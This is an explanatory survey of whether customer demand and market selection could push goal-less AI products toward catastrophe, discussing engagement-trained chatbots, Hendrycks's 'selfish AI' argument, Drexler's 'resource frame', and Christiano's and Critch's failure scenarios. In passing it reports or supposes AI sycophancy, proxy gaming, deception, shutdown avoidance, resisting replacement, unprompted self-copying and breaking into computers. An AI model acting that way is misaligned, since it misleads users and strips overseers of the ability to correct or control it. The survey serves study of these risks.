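# Can customer demand for AI products cause a catastrophe when no AI has goals of its own?

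## What it means for demand to select AI without goals

Selection by demand is the process by which firms copy and develop the product versions that customers choose, keep using or rate highly, and drop the others. It shapes cars and breakfast cereals as well as products that run on artificial intelligence (AI), such as chatbots, companion apps, recommender systems that pick videos and posts, and agents that do office work. The customer is whoever's choice keeps a product on the market. For a subscription chatbot, that is a consumer or a business buyer. For a free chatbot with advertisements, it is partly the advertiser, who pays for users' attention.

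Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe start from goal-directed AI, which chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome, and changes them when obstacles appear. A smaller literature places the danger in the selection process. The technologist Eric Drexler, in *The Resource Frame* (2026), worries about AI that evolves towards pleasing people and has no built-in drive to survive. On this view, buyers' ordinary choices could spread products that weaken human judgment or control until nobody can undo the result.

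### Lewontin's conditions

Darwin's theory explains how a process without foresight can push a population in a definite direction. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), those differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference (inheritance). Lewontin first wrote that fitness must pass from parent to offspring, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall people have more children than short people in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer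 affects how many children people have.

This doesn't require genes, and Lewontin expressly allowed for cultural inheritance. It doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria can both multiply in unlimited broth, and the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share. The same is true in an expanding market. Suppose an assistant comes in two versions, one with 20% of the users and growing by 10% a month, the other with 80% and growing by 5%. After two years, the faster-growing version will have about 43% of all users, even though neither version ever shrank. For products, fitness means how quickly a version or trait gains copies or users compared with its rivals.

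Godfrey-Smith holds that selection does not require random variation, so it can act on products that engineers design on purpose as well as on blind mutations. He says biology draws no theoretically important line between natural selection and selection by human choice. But when the variation is itself directed, he adds, selection may explain less of the outcome. If a firm sets out to build a flattering chatbot and succeeds, selection explains only why the chatbot spread, because the flattery came from the design. He also doubts that removing the weak is enough by itself. If a firm withdraws its unpopular versions and builds nothing from the rest, no trait has passed to a new generation.

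In a test of Meta's assistant, versions of the product varied and users responded to them at different rates, as these conditions require. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to a prediction of whether the user would tap a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They then assigned users to the versions at random. Users gave only about one heart per thousand messages, but the version with a moderate weight drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a heavy weight drew 28% more. Scores for helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

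Inheritance only shows up over a sequence of versions, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The team at Meta built 15 successive versions of the model behind the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to raise engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. Eight versions reached the public, and seven of those beat the version they were tested against. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Each version was trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1, rather than copied from the one before, so traits passed between versions through the training data. Users' conversations with the current version supplied new prompts, scoring models picked the most engaging of several candidate answers, and those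 answers became training material for the next version. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of indirect transmission is enough for inheritance, because even developers who train a system from scratch reuse data, architectures and training environments that worked before, and rival firms imitate what sells.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and adapt each other's. They found that models from the same family share more traits than unrelated ones. Traits also drift over generations, for instance from supporting many languages towards supporting only English. These findings are good evidence of variation and inheritance, but weaker evidence of selection by customers, because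 developers' convenience could produce the same drift.

### Where customers act

Customers can influence an AI product while the firm trains it, while the firm decides whether to release it, and once it is on the market.

Demand influences training through ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of those signals can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the chat window. Firms also pay people to compare answers, then use the comparisons to train a preference model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on paid annotators because data from real users proved so noisy. Either way, the score is a proxy for something harder to measure. Han and colleagues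 chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The heart data don't show whether continued use is in the user's long-term interest.

Before release, firms run A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and the old one to another 10%, then read the results after a week. A week is long enough to see whether people come back, but far too short to see a harm that takes a year to develop. In April 2025, good A/B results helped an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o reach the public, but OpenAI withdrew it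 within days for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

After release, selection depends on sales and continued use. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) shows uneven demand on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can reach hundreds of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). Some models had no use, while others took in around 55 million tokens, or word fragments, a day. According to Hendrycks, when a product sells, its supplier tends to keep improving it and competitors tend to copy it. Hendrycks also notes that a product can spread merely by appearing useful.

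These stages do not always favour the same traits. In Nie and colleagues' series, the model that predicted users' preferences rated the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But among actual users, regularity of use barely rose and depth of use fell by 2.9%. Optimising hard for a proxy had produced a product that people used less, and the team afterwards capped how far it would push the score. A trait therefore has to pass several stages, and some harmful traits will fail at one of them.

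The filters all respond to behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make this point about any human-controlled "breeding" of AI. As systems become more complex, they argue, people can judge them only by what they do in tests, and rare catastrophic failures may never appear in those tests. Slow harm to the user's own judgment is even harder to catch, because the user is also the one rating the AI.

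### What "no goals" can mean

The phrase "no agent has goals" is ambiguous. If "agent" includes the people and businesses in a market, the claim is false of every real economy. Buyers want help or companionship, advertisers want attention, and Nie and colleagues state that they wanted more engagement.

On a narrower reading, no AI has goals of its own. The system may carry out a task for a user, even a long one, but it pursues nothing beyond what its users and owners have asked for. On a further reading, no agent, human or machine, aims at the harmful result. Either condition can hold without the other. If a dictator orders obedient machines to kill a population, the AI has no goals of its own, but the dictator intends the harm. Conversely, an AI with a project of its own might take over a power grid as an instrumental goal (a step that serves many different ends) and kill people only as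 a side effect, so that nobody aimed at the deaths. The claim about demand has to exclude both cases, so it requires that no AI has goals of its own and that nobody aims at the catastrophe. The evidence has to address the two conditions together.

A firm can know that its product causes harm without aiming at that harm. For example, it may see that its companion app makes some customers dependent and keep selling it for the revenue. The claim is compatible with a great deal of this knowing negligence.

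Han and colleagues found a small example of an unwanted effect. People tend to tap the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. Training on hearts therefore made the model say "bye" more often. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% in the version with no weight on hearts to 2.0% and then 2.8% in the others, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn to users who had not finished. No engineer had asked for this behaviour, and the correlation in the training data explains it without any plan on the model's part.

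*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, because the experiment deliberately recreated Lewontin's conditions. Twenty copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. In one market, each agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token it produced. A new agent with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced each agent that went bankrupt. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no feedback or memory. Over ten runs, the average length of an answer fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" had spread through the population. In a second market, which fined wrong answers and charged nothing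 for length, accuracy rose to 94%. In a control with no selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%. That rise is too uncertain to conclude much from, but it makes the rewording an unlikely cause of the first market's fall in accuracy.

The agents could not have been scheming to save money, since they did not know that length cost anything, and the payment rule did not require wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed because this model calculates better when it writes out its working, so pressure to shorten answers also made them less accurate. The experiment supports both halves of the claim, at least for a toy market. But its imaginary customers pay for any answer, right or wrong, while real buyers of arithmetic would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The result applies best to services whose quality buyers cannot or do not check.

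### Catastrophe, lock-in and ordinary harm

Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. This definition deliberately excludes lesser harms. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice, or an app that takes up a teenager's evenings, does real harm and may contribute to a death. But people can still notice, complain, sue, legislate or stop buying, and the firm can withdraw the product. A harm can affect millions of people without being a catastrophe, as long as those means of correction work.

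Lock-in occurs when switching away from a product or practice is so difficult or expensive that people keep using it even when they would prefer another. It need not be catastrophic. An office can be stuck for a decade with accounting software that everyone dislikes. For AI assistants, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists a user's chat history and the personalisation based on it among the obstacles to switching, because they are hard to move to another provider. The paper also reports that, among business customers in mid-2025, closed models, which customers can use only on their owners' terms, handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost around six times as much as open models that performed about 90% as well. That looks like reluctance to switch, though some buyers may have found the last 10% worth paying for. By July 2026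 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, so developers on that platform were evidently not locked in. However, OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so the figures are weak evidence about a consumer with years of conversations stored in one app, or a ministry that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

### The argument in four links

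The argument that demand could cause a catastrophe has four steps, each of which can fail on its own.

1. Customers favour a harmful trait. They may like the trait itself, as with flattery, or like something that comes bundled with it, as cheapness came bundled with wrong answers in the simulated market. The step fails if the harm is visible enough to drive them away.
2. The market spreads the trait. Firms have to carry it from version to version, and rivals have to copy it or lose ground. The step fails if enough customers pay for an alternative, or if firms hold back, as Han and colleagues did when the farewells made them limit the weight on hearts.
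3. The harm grows to catastrophic scale. A hundred million flattered users are not yet a loss of control over the future. Something has to turn many private harms into a public one, for example gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces people in them.
4. Nobody reverses it in time. Buyers, firms, courts and governments must all fail to act before lock-in sets in, or before the deaths occur. The step becomes likelier if the harm weakens the judgment of the very people who would have to notice it.

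All four steps must hold for the argument to succeed, so it is weaker than its weakest step. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of holding given the steps before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. Strong evidence for one step does not make up for a gap in another. Experiments and product data can directly test whether customers favour a harmful trait and whether firms spread it. Nobody has observed an AI product causing a catastrophe that society then failed to reverse, so evidence on whether the harm would grow and whether society would fail to stop it has to come from models, scenarios and the record of other dangerous products.

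## Whether the market breeds selfish AI or pleasing AI

Demand can make AI more dangerous only if customers reward dangerous traits. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI agree that a kind of selection is under way but disagree about which traits it favours. Hendrycks expects selfish AI that spreads at people's expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), expect obedient AI, because people decide which systems to develop and copy. Drexler, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), also expects obedient AI but thinks that systems that please people could still cause a catastrophe.

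### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He supports the premise about competition by pointing out that AI has already become harder to inspect. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. Modern systems learn from data in ways their makers cannot fully explain, and they replaced the older kind because they perform better. He adds that even if one developer builds AI that puts people first, a rival can build AI that does not and take over the market.

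Hendrycks uses biology to link selection with selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers then mate again sooner, so a gene for sparing those cubs would soon die out. Animals also help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for doing so would protect humans. One reason is kinship, but AI systems resemble each other far more than they resemble us. Another is that the favour may be returned, but people may have little to offer machines that outperform them at everything.

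By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information (its code or design, for example) to spread, often at others' expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless counts as selfish, as does a technology that addicts its users. The definition doesn't require intention, so it suits a claim about AI without goals, but it is broad enough to include a mechanical loom, since looms spread by displacing weavers. Showing that AI will be selfish in this sense therefore doesn't show that it will be dangerous.

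Hendrycks's main example concerns the rules that companies give their agents. A company might tell an agent to plan a marketing campaign and add a side-constraint, or limit on how it does the task, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company might say "don't get caught breaking the law". The lax agent can do everything the strict one can, plus a few more profitable things, so he expects lax agents to win.

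An invented example shows how the advantage arises. Suppose every job earns $100, and in one job out of 20 an illegal shortcut would bring in another $200. If the authorities catch 10% of offenders and fine them $1,000 each, the shortcut costs $100 on average, leaving a gain of $100. Over 20 jobs, the strict agent earns $2,000 and the lax one about $2,100. If the authorities catch 30% instead, the shortcut loses money on average, so the lax agent stops taking it and both earn $2,000.

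The lax agent never falls behind here, assuming that it judges the risks correctly and that clients don't care which kind of agent they deal with. If clients could tell the two apart and would pay 5% more for the strict one, the lax agent would lose its advantage.

The lax agent is also completely obedient. A company chose the weaker rule and profits from it, while the harm falls on the people the law was meant to protect. The example is therefore better evidence that business customers can select harmful AI than that AI will turn against its owners.

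Hendrycks reintroduces AI goals to explain how lawbreaking could lead to a loss of human control. He expects the most successful agents to deceive people in order to complete their tasks, to seek power because it is useful for almost anything, and to avoid shutdown because an agent that is switched off can't complete its tasks. Some might eventually rewrite themselves to value their own spread above everything else. He acknowledges that intent makes the danger much worse. Radiation from a damaged reactor also spreads, but an AI with intent can plan ways around the people trying to contain it.

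Other arguments in the same paper don't depend on such planning. Very helpful AI could leave people unable to manage without it, and agreeable AI companions could crowd out human relationships, although in both cases the AI would only be doing what people had asked. Hendrycks also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one tied into a company's daily operations. The second is likely to last longer, even if nobody meant to make it hard to remove. People who rely on an AI for emotional support may also resist switching it off, even if it becomes dangerous in some other way. These passages come close to Drexler's view, and they fit the claim about demand much better than the paper's main conclusion does.

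### Breeding and running wild

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. Dogs that attack people are often killed or at least leave no puppies, so aggression towards humans lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

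They describe the difference as one of degree, using a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations along several scales. In a textbook case of Darwinian evolution, organisms copy themselves accurately with occasional small errors, inherit their traits from a few parents, and succeed or fail because of those traits. Other cases have only some of these features. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

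AI development is far from textbook natural selection on several of the scales. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so traits cross from one line of products to another, and a new model can be a large leap instead of a small variation. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on human direction. Engineers have some idea of which changes will help and, more importantly, people decide which results to keep. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

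Hendrycks anticipates this objection. He writes that managers who appear to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps their company competitive, so he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Competition does narrow a firm's choices, but it does not determine which traits are selected. A firm that must satisfy its customers to avoid bankruptcy has to supply what they reward, and if they reward obedience, fiercer competition will produce more obedient AI.

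The domestication argument depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. Biologists usually judge domestication by whether people control an animal's reproduction. Animals that escape this control go feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfish and power-hungry machines that Hendrycks fears, which they call a grave danger.

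Experiments in closed computer environments support that prediction. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) describes Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception emerged there without anyone selecting for them. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standard and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without that control. They think AI research is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

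One example from Müller and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that this is breeding, because the agents are selected to reproduce largely by their scores on coding tests that people chose. In their answer, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this copying did not evolve, but think it could make evolution possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

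### How Boudry's view has changed

In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular essay about the paper, Boudry (2025) argued that the danger of a superintelligent computer depends on whether it evolved by natural selection. His 2026 essays keep this central claim, but he has changed his mind about how likely feral AI is and how much damage it would do. The paper treated an accidental release as hard to rule out. By 2026, Boudry found it plausible that some AI was bound to go feral, by accident or through malice.

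Boudry now considers the consequences less serious. Computer viruses have been spreading for decades, and he expects feral AI to lead to a similar arms race with defenders, but not to the end of the world. He still wants to prevent it, and in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The comparison with viruses is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses do not evolve by themselves, as he and Friederich point out in their paper.

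Boudry has also become more willing to dismiss other routes to dangerous AI. The paper left aside the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gain power, but he now calls that argument weak and speculative. His evidence is that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that great skill at one task need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program only chooses chess moves, so it is a poor guide to agents that send emails and spend money.

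Boudry makes another concession that matters more for the claim about demand. Müller and his co-authors had objected that even if developers breed AI for docility, the platforms that use it may select for engagement. Boudry agrees that this could do social harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He denies only that blind evolution would be responsible, because the harm would come from human intentions such as making a profit. He also calls current assistants sycophantic and attributes this to the same commercial and regulatory pressure that makes them helpful and cooperative, so on his account flattery is one result of successful domestication.

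### Selected to please

Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals, but he uses the comparison to identify a danger. *The Resource Frame*, the January 2026 revision of his essay, contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent system to behave like an animal, with goals of its own and an urge to survive. In the "resource frame", intelligence is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. The November 2025 version made the same argument without these names.

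Drexler prefers the resource frame because of what developers select. An animal that fails to survive leaves no descendants, so every living animal comes from an unbroken line of survivors. But developers keep the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), architectures, training methods and data that give good results, and they don't score a model on its own survival. Many products are also temporary combinations of several models, with no lasting individual that could have an interest in its future. Drexler concludes that, by default, AI applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task and has no urge to act otherwise.

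He does not rule out goal-directed AI, because models imitate people who want power or fear death, and some training methods could produce lasting goals. He considers economic pressure a worse source of such behaviour. But he thinks developers can deal with these causes one by one, because none of them is inherent to intelligence.

Drexler thinks the market mostly selects for AI that is useful and pleasing to people. Breeders likewise wanted docile cattle and trainable horses, and the resulting animals often do badly in the wild. The same pressure on AI makes a machine rebellion less likely, but he thinks it could still have catastrophic consequences for people's agency, judgment and values. AI systems may become very good at giving people what they appear to want, in ways that leave people worse off.

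His main analogy is social media. He writes that algorithms that maximise engagement produce addiction and polarisation and weaken people's shared sense of reality, and that recommender systems narrow what people see while making them feel good. These systems have no goals of their own, and they cause harm by succeeding on the measure that people chose for them.

The analogy makes the mechanism plausible, but it does not show that the mechanism would lead to catastrophe. Drexler cites no studies of the effects he attributes to social media, and even if he is right about all of them, people can still correct these harms. For the step from such harms to catastrophe, he cites a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in a footnote. Drexler acknowledges that he has not explained how far the comparison with domestic animals extends, what optimising for human satisfaction looks like on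 a large scale, or why giving people what they want can be catastrophic. He leaves the same gaps in the revised essay, but notes that other articles in his series cover some of these topics.

*The Resource Frame* also argues that the burden of proof falls on people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous. They must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, whereas their opponents need only show that some designs remain under control. This argument works against the claim that intelligence always brings a will to power, but not against a claim about selection, because a safe design can exist and still lose in the market. Hendrycks already assumes that some developers will build safe AI, and worries that customers will buy something else. The same problem affects Drexler's proposed remedy, in which AI systems draw up and carry out plans while people keep the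 decisions. Customers may leave people out if doing so is faster and cheaper.

### Whose wishes the breeder serves

A farmer who breeds dairy cows usually keeps them, and so has good reason not to breed dangerous ones. In the AI market, the firm does the breeding but the user lives with the result. The firm's wishes protect the user only as far as the user's welfare affects the firm's income.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders have selected dogs, such as the American Bully XL, for viciousness, and these dogs can endanger even their owners. An army could likewise select AI weapons for viciousness. In both cases, people fully control reproduction, and the product is dangerous because someone wanted it to be.

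Crops are a better comparison for chatbots because they can harm people without any aggression. Müller and his co-authors asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry objects to such language because growers' and buyers' preferences already explain why the plants changed. That is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't make the crops less harmful to consumers or undermine the claim about demand, which doesn't require the beet to have intentions.

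Boudry goes further and blames "bad actors" and "human adversaries with bad intentions". Some firms may deserve this blame, but the process does not depend on bad intentions. For example, the Meta team that trained chatbot characters for engagement had an ordinary commercial aim.

His answer to the objection that no single authority controls AI breeding raises another problem. He points out that thousands of separate breeders produced medieval crops and dog breeds through countless decisions, often unconscious ones. But the paper had based its reassurance on selection by intelligent people with foresight, and unconscious choices involve very little foresight about the overall result.
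Such choices are typical of a market in which customers pick their own chatbots without anyone deciding how chatbots as a whole develop. As Boudry and Friederich explain, Darwin treated unconscious selection as an intermediate case between deliberate breeding and blind natural selection.

Boudry suggests that having many breeders is safer, because people with different tastes will pull AI in different directions, as they did with dogs. This makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. Having many breeders offers less protection where tastes coincide. Most people like sugar, for example, so food makers who differ in everything else have the same reason to add it. Experiments can show whether a liking for flattery is more like the taste for a particular dog or the taste for sugar.

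### What buyers can see

In a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that a human breeder can act only on "external and visible characters", while natural selection also works on every internal organ. This matches the point Müller and his co-authors make about judging AI by its behaviour. Boudry replies that their point is probably true and that this carries some risk, but that the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

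The reply is right that breeders don't have to understand an animal's insides, but they do have to notice what the animal does. A dog bite is obvious immediately, and there is little doubt which dog did it. Boudry and Friederich mention that some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. People who get sick soon after a meal at least have a clue to the cause. They may have no clue when an assistant gradually weakens its user's judgment.

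The reassurance that Boudry and Friederich take from older technologies is limited in the same way, because markets alone offer little protection against a harm that buyers cannot detect. They argue that competition between airlines went together with safer flying because passengers care about safety and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers hear about plane crashes, though. Nuclear power also became safer, but a household cannot inspect the reactor that supplies its electricity, so safety there has to rest on standards that experts set and enforce.

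When AI flatters its users, the market may even reward the harm. Hendrycks explains that people who try to reward a model for being right actually reward it for saying what they believe is right. If they are mistaken, agreeing with them earns more approval than correcting them. He expects this to matter more once AI knows more than its users, because they will be less able to check its answers.

An assistant that openly tried to gain power over its owner would put off most buyers, so it could spread only by hiding what it was doing. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which hides selfish aims must already have them, so concealment cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A flattering assistant does not need to hide its harmful trait, because its users enjoy it.

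One of Boudry's readers suggested that selection may act on the combination of a person and an AI. If so, bad intentions and market pressure could spread harm long before any AI becomes independent. Boudry answered that societies have always developed defences against people who misuse tools, from locks to antivirus software, and are already doing so against AI scams and deepfakes. But those defences depend on somebody noticing an attack. A scam victim usually notices the missing money, whereas a person who likes being agreed with may never see anything to report, so researchers or regulators would have to find the harm.

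## Scenarios in which no AI plans the catastrophe

Several writers have tried to describe how ordinary choices by buyers, firms and governments could turn the private harms of AI products into a catastrophe. Their scenarios are thought experiments, so they can show that a chain of events makes sense but not how likely it is. A good scenario explains who makes the choice at each step, what that choice rewards, and why nobody can undo it.

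### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with the difference between persuading people and helping them. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how many crimes it has prevented.

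Machine learning is very good at improving a number that gives quick feedback, so Christiano expects AI to favour goals that people can measure over goals that they can't. In Part I of the essay, companies, police forces and legislators adopt systems that improve the figures others judge them by. At first the world improves along with the figures, but later the figures keep improving when the world doesn't. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers skilled at making them feel they have done good.

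People notice some of this and respond with better measures and new rules, which work for a while. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they use AI for the repairs too, and judge that AI by yet another proxy. In the end, millions of systems with simple targets work against any large reform. Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for some time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Human values would gradually become one of many forces shaping the future.

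Consumers make only some of the choices in this scenario. They decide which companies profit, while officials choose the policing system and voters choose the legislators, and all three groups reward good scores.

Something similar has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. The results affected promotions and pay, and officers began to leave crimes out of the records. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough, since Clarke takes them from a podcast, but they suggest that crime fell a great deal even though the reported rate was badly misleading. The misreporting was eventually discovered.

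Clarke points out that AI doesn't directly wipe out humanity in Part I, so the scenario is a catastrophe only if the world fails to correct course. Clarke suggests five reasons why it might fail. Each firm or agency would lose out if it alone gave up a profitable system. The people who benefit would lobby against restrictions. Honest observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because every official indicator would look good. These three obstacles could delay a correction for a long time, but only the other two could make it impossible. Society might close its medical and law schools once machines did the work, leaving nobody able to take over again, and the AI systems themselves might resist being replaced.

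Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales gave the British a foothold. In 1848 they bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and they later turned to confiscation and war. The case shows how a whole people can lose control over its future through trades that make sense for each seller. It is weaker evidence for a catastrophe that nobody intends, because the British had aims of their own and used force.

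### Could simple optimisers defeat human opposition?

Critics have challenged several steps in Christiano's story, most seriously the assumption that narrow AI could learn to deceive people on a large scale. Narrow AI learns from quick feedback, and such deception provides very little. For example, it may take months to find out whether a particular form of extortion leads to an arrest. A police system that hid its failures would also have to keep surveys and journalists from exposing them. A system that could outwit determined opponents in this way would need a broad understanding of the world, and would look a lot like the goal-directed AI that the scenario seemed not to need.

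Christiano has replied that he never meant to limit the story to narrow AI, and at least one critic has accepted that reading it that way was probably a mistake. In his account, developers work by trial and error, keeping whichever system scores well without understanding how it works. The system itself may understand the world perfectly well.

This answer makes the story more plausible but less useful as support for the claim about demand, because systems that reason about the world and act to protect their scores from reformers are goal-directed. Christiano presents the story as a result of failing to build intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its user or owner wants. Clarke's discussion of how AI might resist replacement shows why goals matter. A police system that only has to minimise complaints by the end of the day would not run a campaign to convince the public that complaining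 is useless, though it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could cut the funding for research into its replacement. Without goal-directed AI, the figures can still drift away from reality, but the organised resistance that makes the drift permanent is much harder to explain.

Part II of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence, and Carl Shulman commented on the essay that AI in such stories would end up commanding military force that humanity could not defeat. These two related threats belong to the literature on AI with goals.

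Critics also doubt that competition would push institutions as hard as Christiano suggests. The largest technology companies have enough cash to survive bad decisions, and governments closely regulate industries such as banking and healthcare. Politicians often ignore even the measurable goals that economists recommend. Christiano replies that competition need not become fiercer, because if AI makes measurable goals easier to achieve, the organisations that pursue them will grow faster than the rest and control a larger share of resources.

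His claim that cautious countries would fall behind is also open to doubt. Military strength may depend on a few key technologies, which a government could develop without handing the rest of society to AI. A government in an arms race might even supervise its economy more closely.

Finally, an automated economy would produce far more data than regulators have today, and systems with opposing targets, such as a supermarket's pricing system and a farmer's, might cancel each other out. But they wouldn't do so where companies' interests coincide. For example, companies that compete for the same customers can all benefit from weaker consumer protection.

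### The production web

Businesses make the decisive choices in the "production web", a scenario from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell assistants that help managers run their firms more profitably, and managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work. Firms that use it less begin to lose business to those that use it more, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities trade mainly with each other because they can agree on deals faster. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and together the firms can operate without outside supplies.

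Consumers have little to complain about at this stage, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow the firms' transactions. Courts can't help much either, because they judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that the firms threaten human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humanity dies out.

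The point of no return comes once people depend on firms that can operate without them, well before anyone starts to die.

Critch retells the story with different participants, and humanity dies out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then attract the firms with looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose influence. Eventually a government could stop the firms only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

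Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is "robust" because it tends to continue when somebody interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter much who performs which step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It can even be easier to change the whole group's plans than to persuade one member to go elsewhere. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because a firm that refuses to automate loses business to one that does. Making one company's AI safer, or closing that company, would therefore not be enough. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

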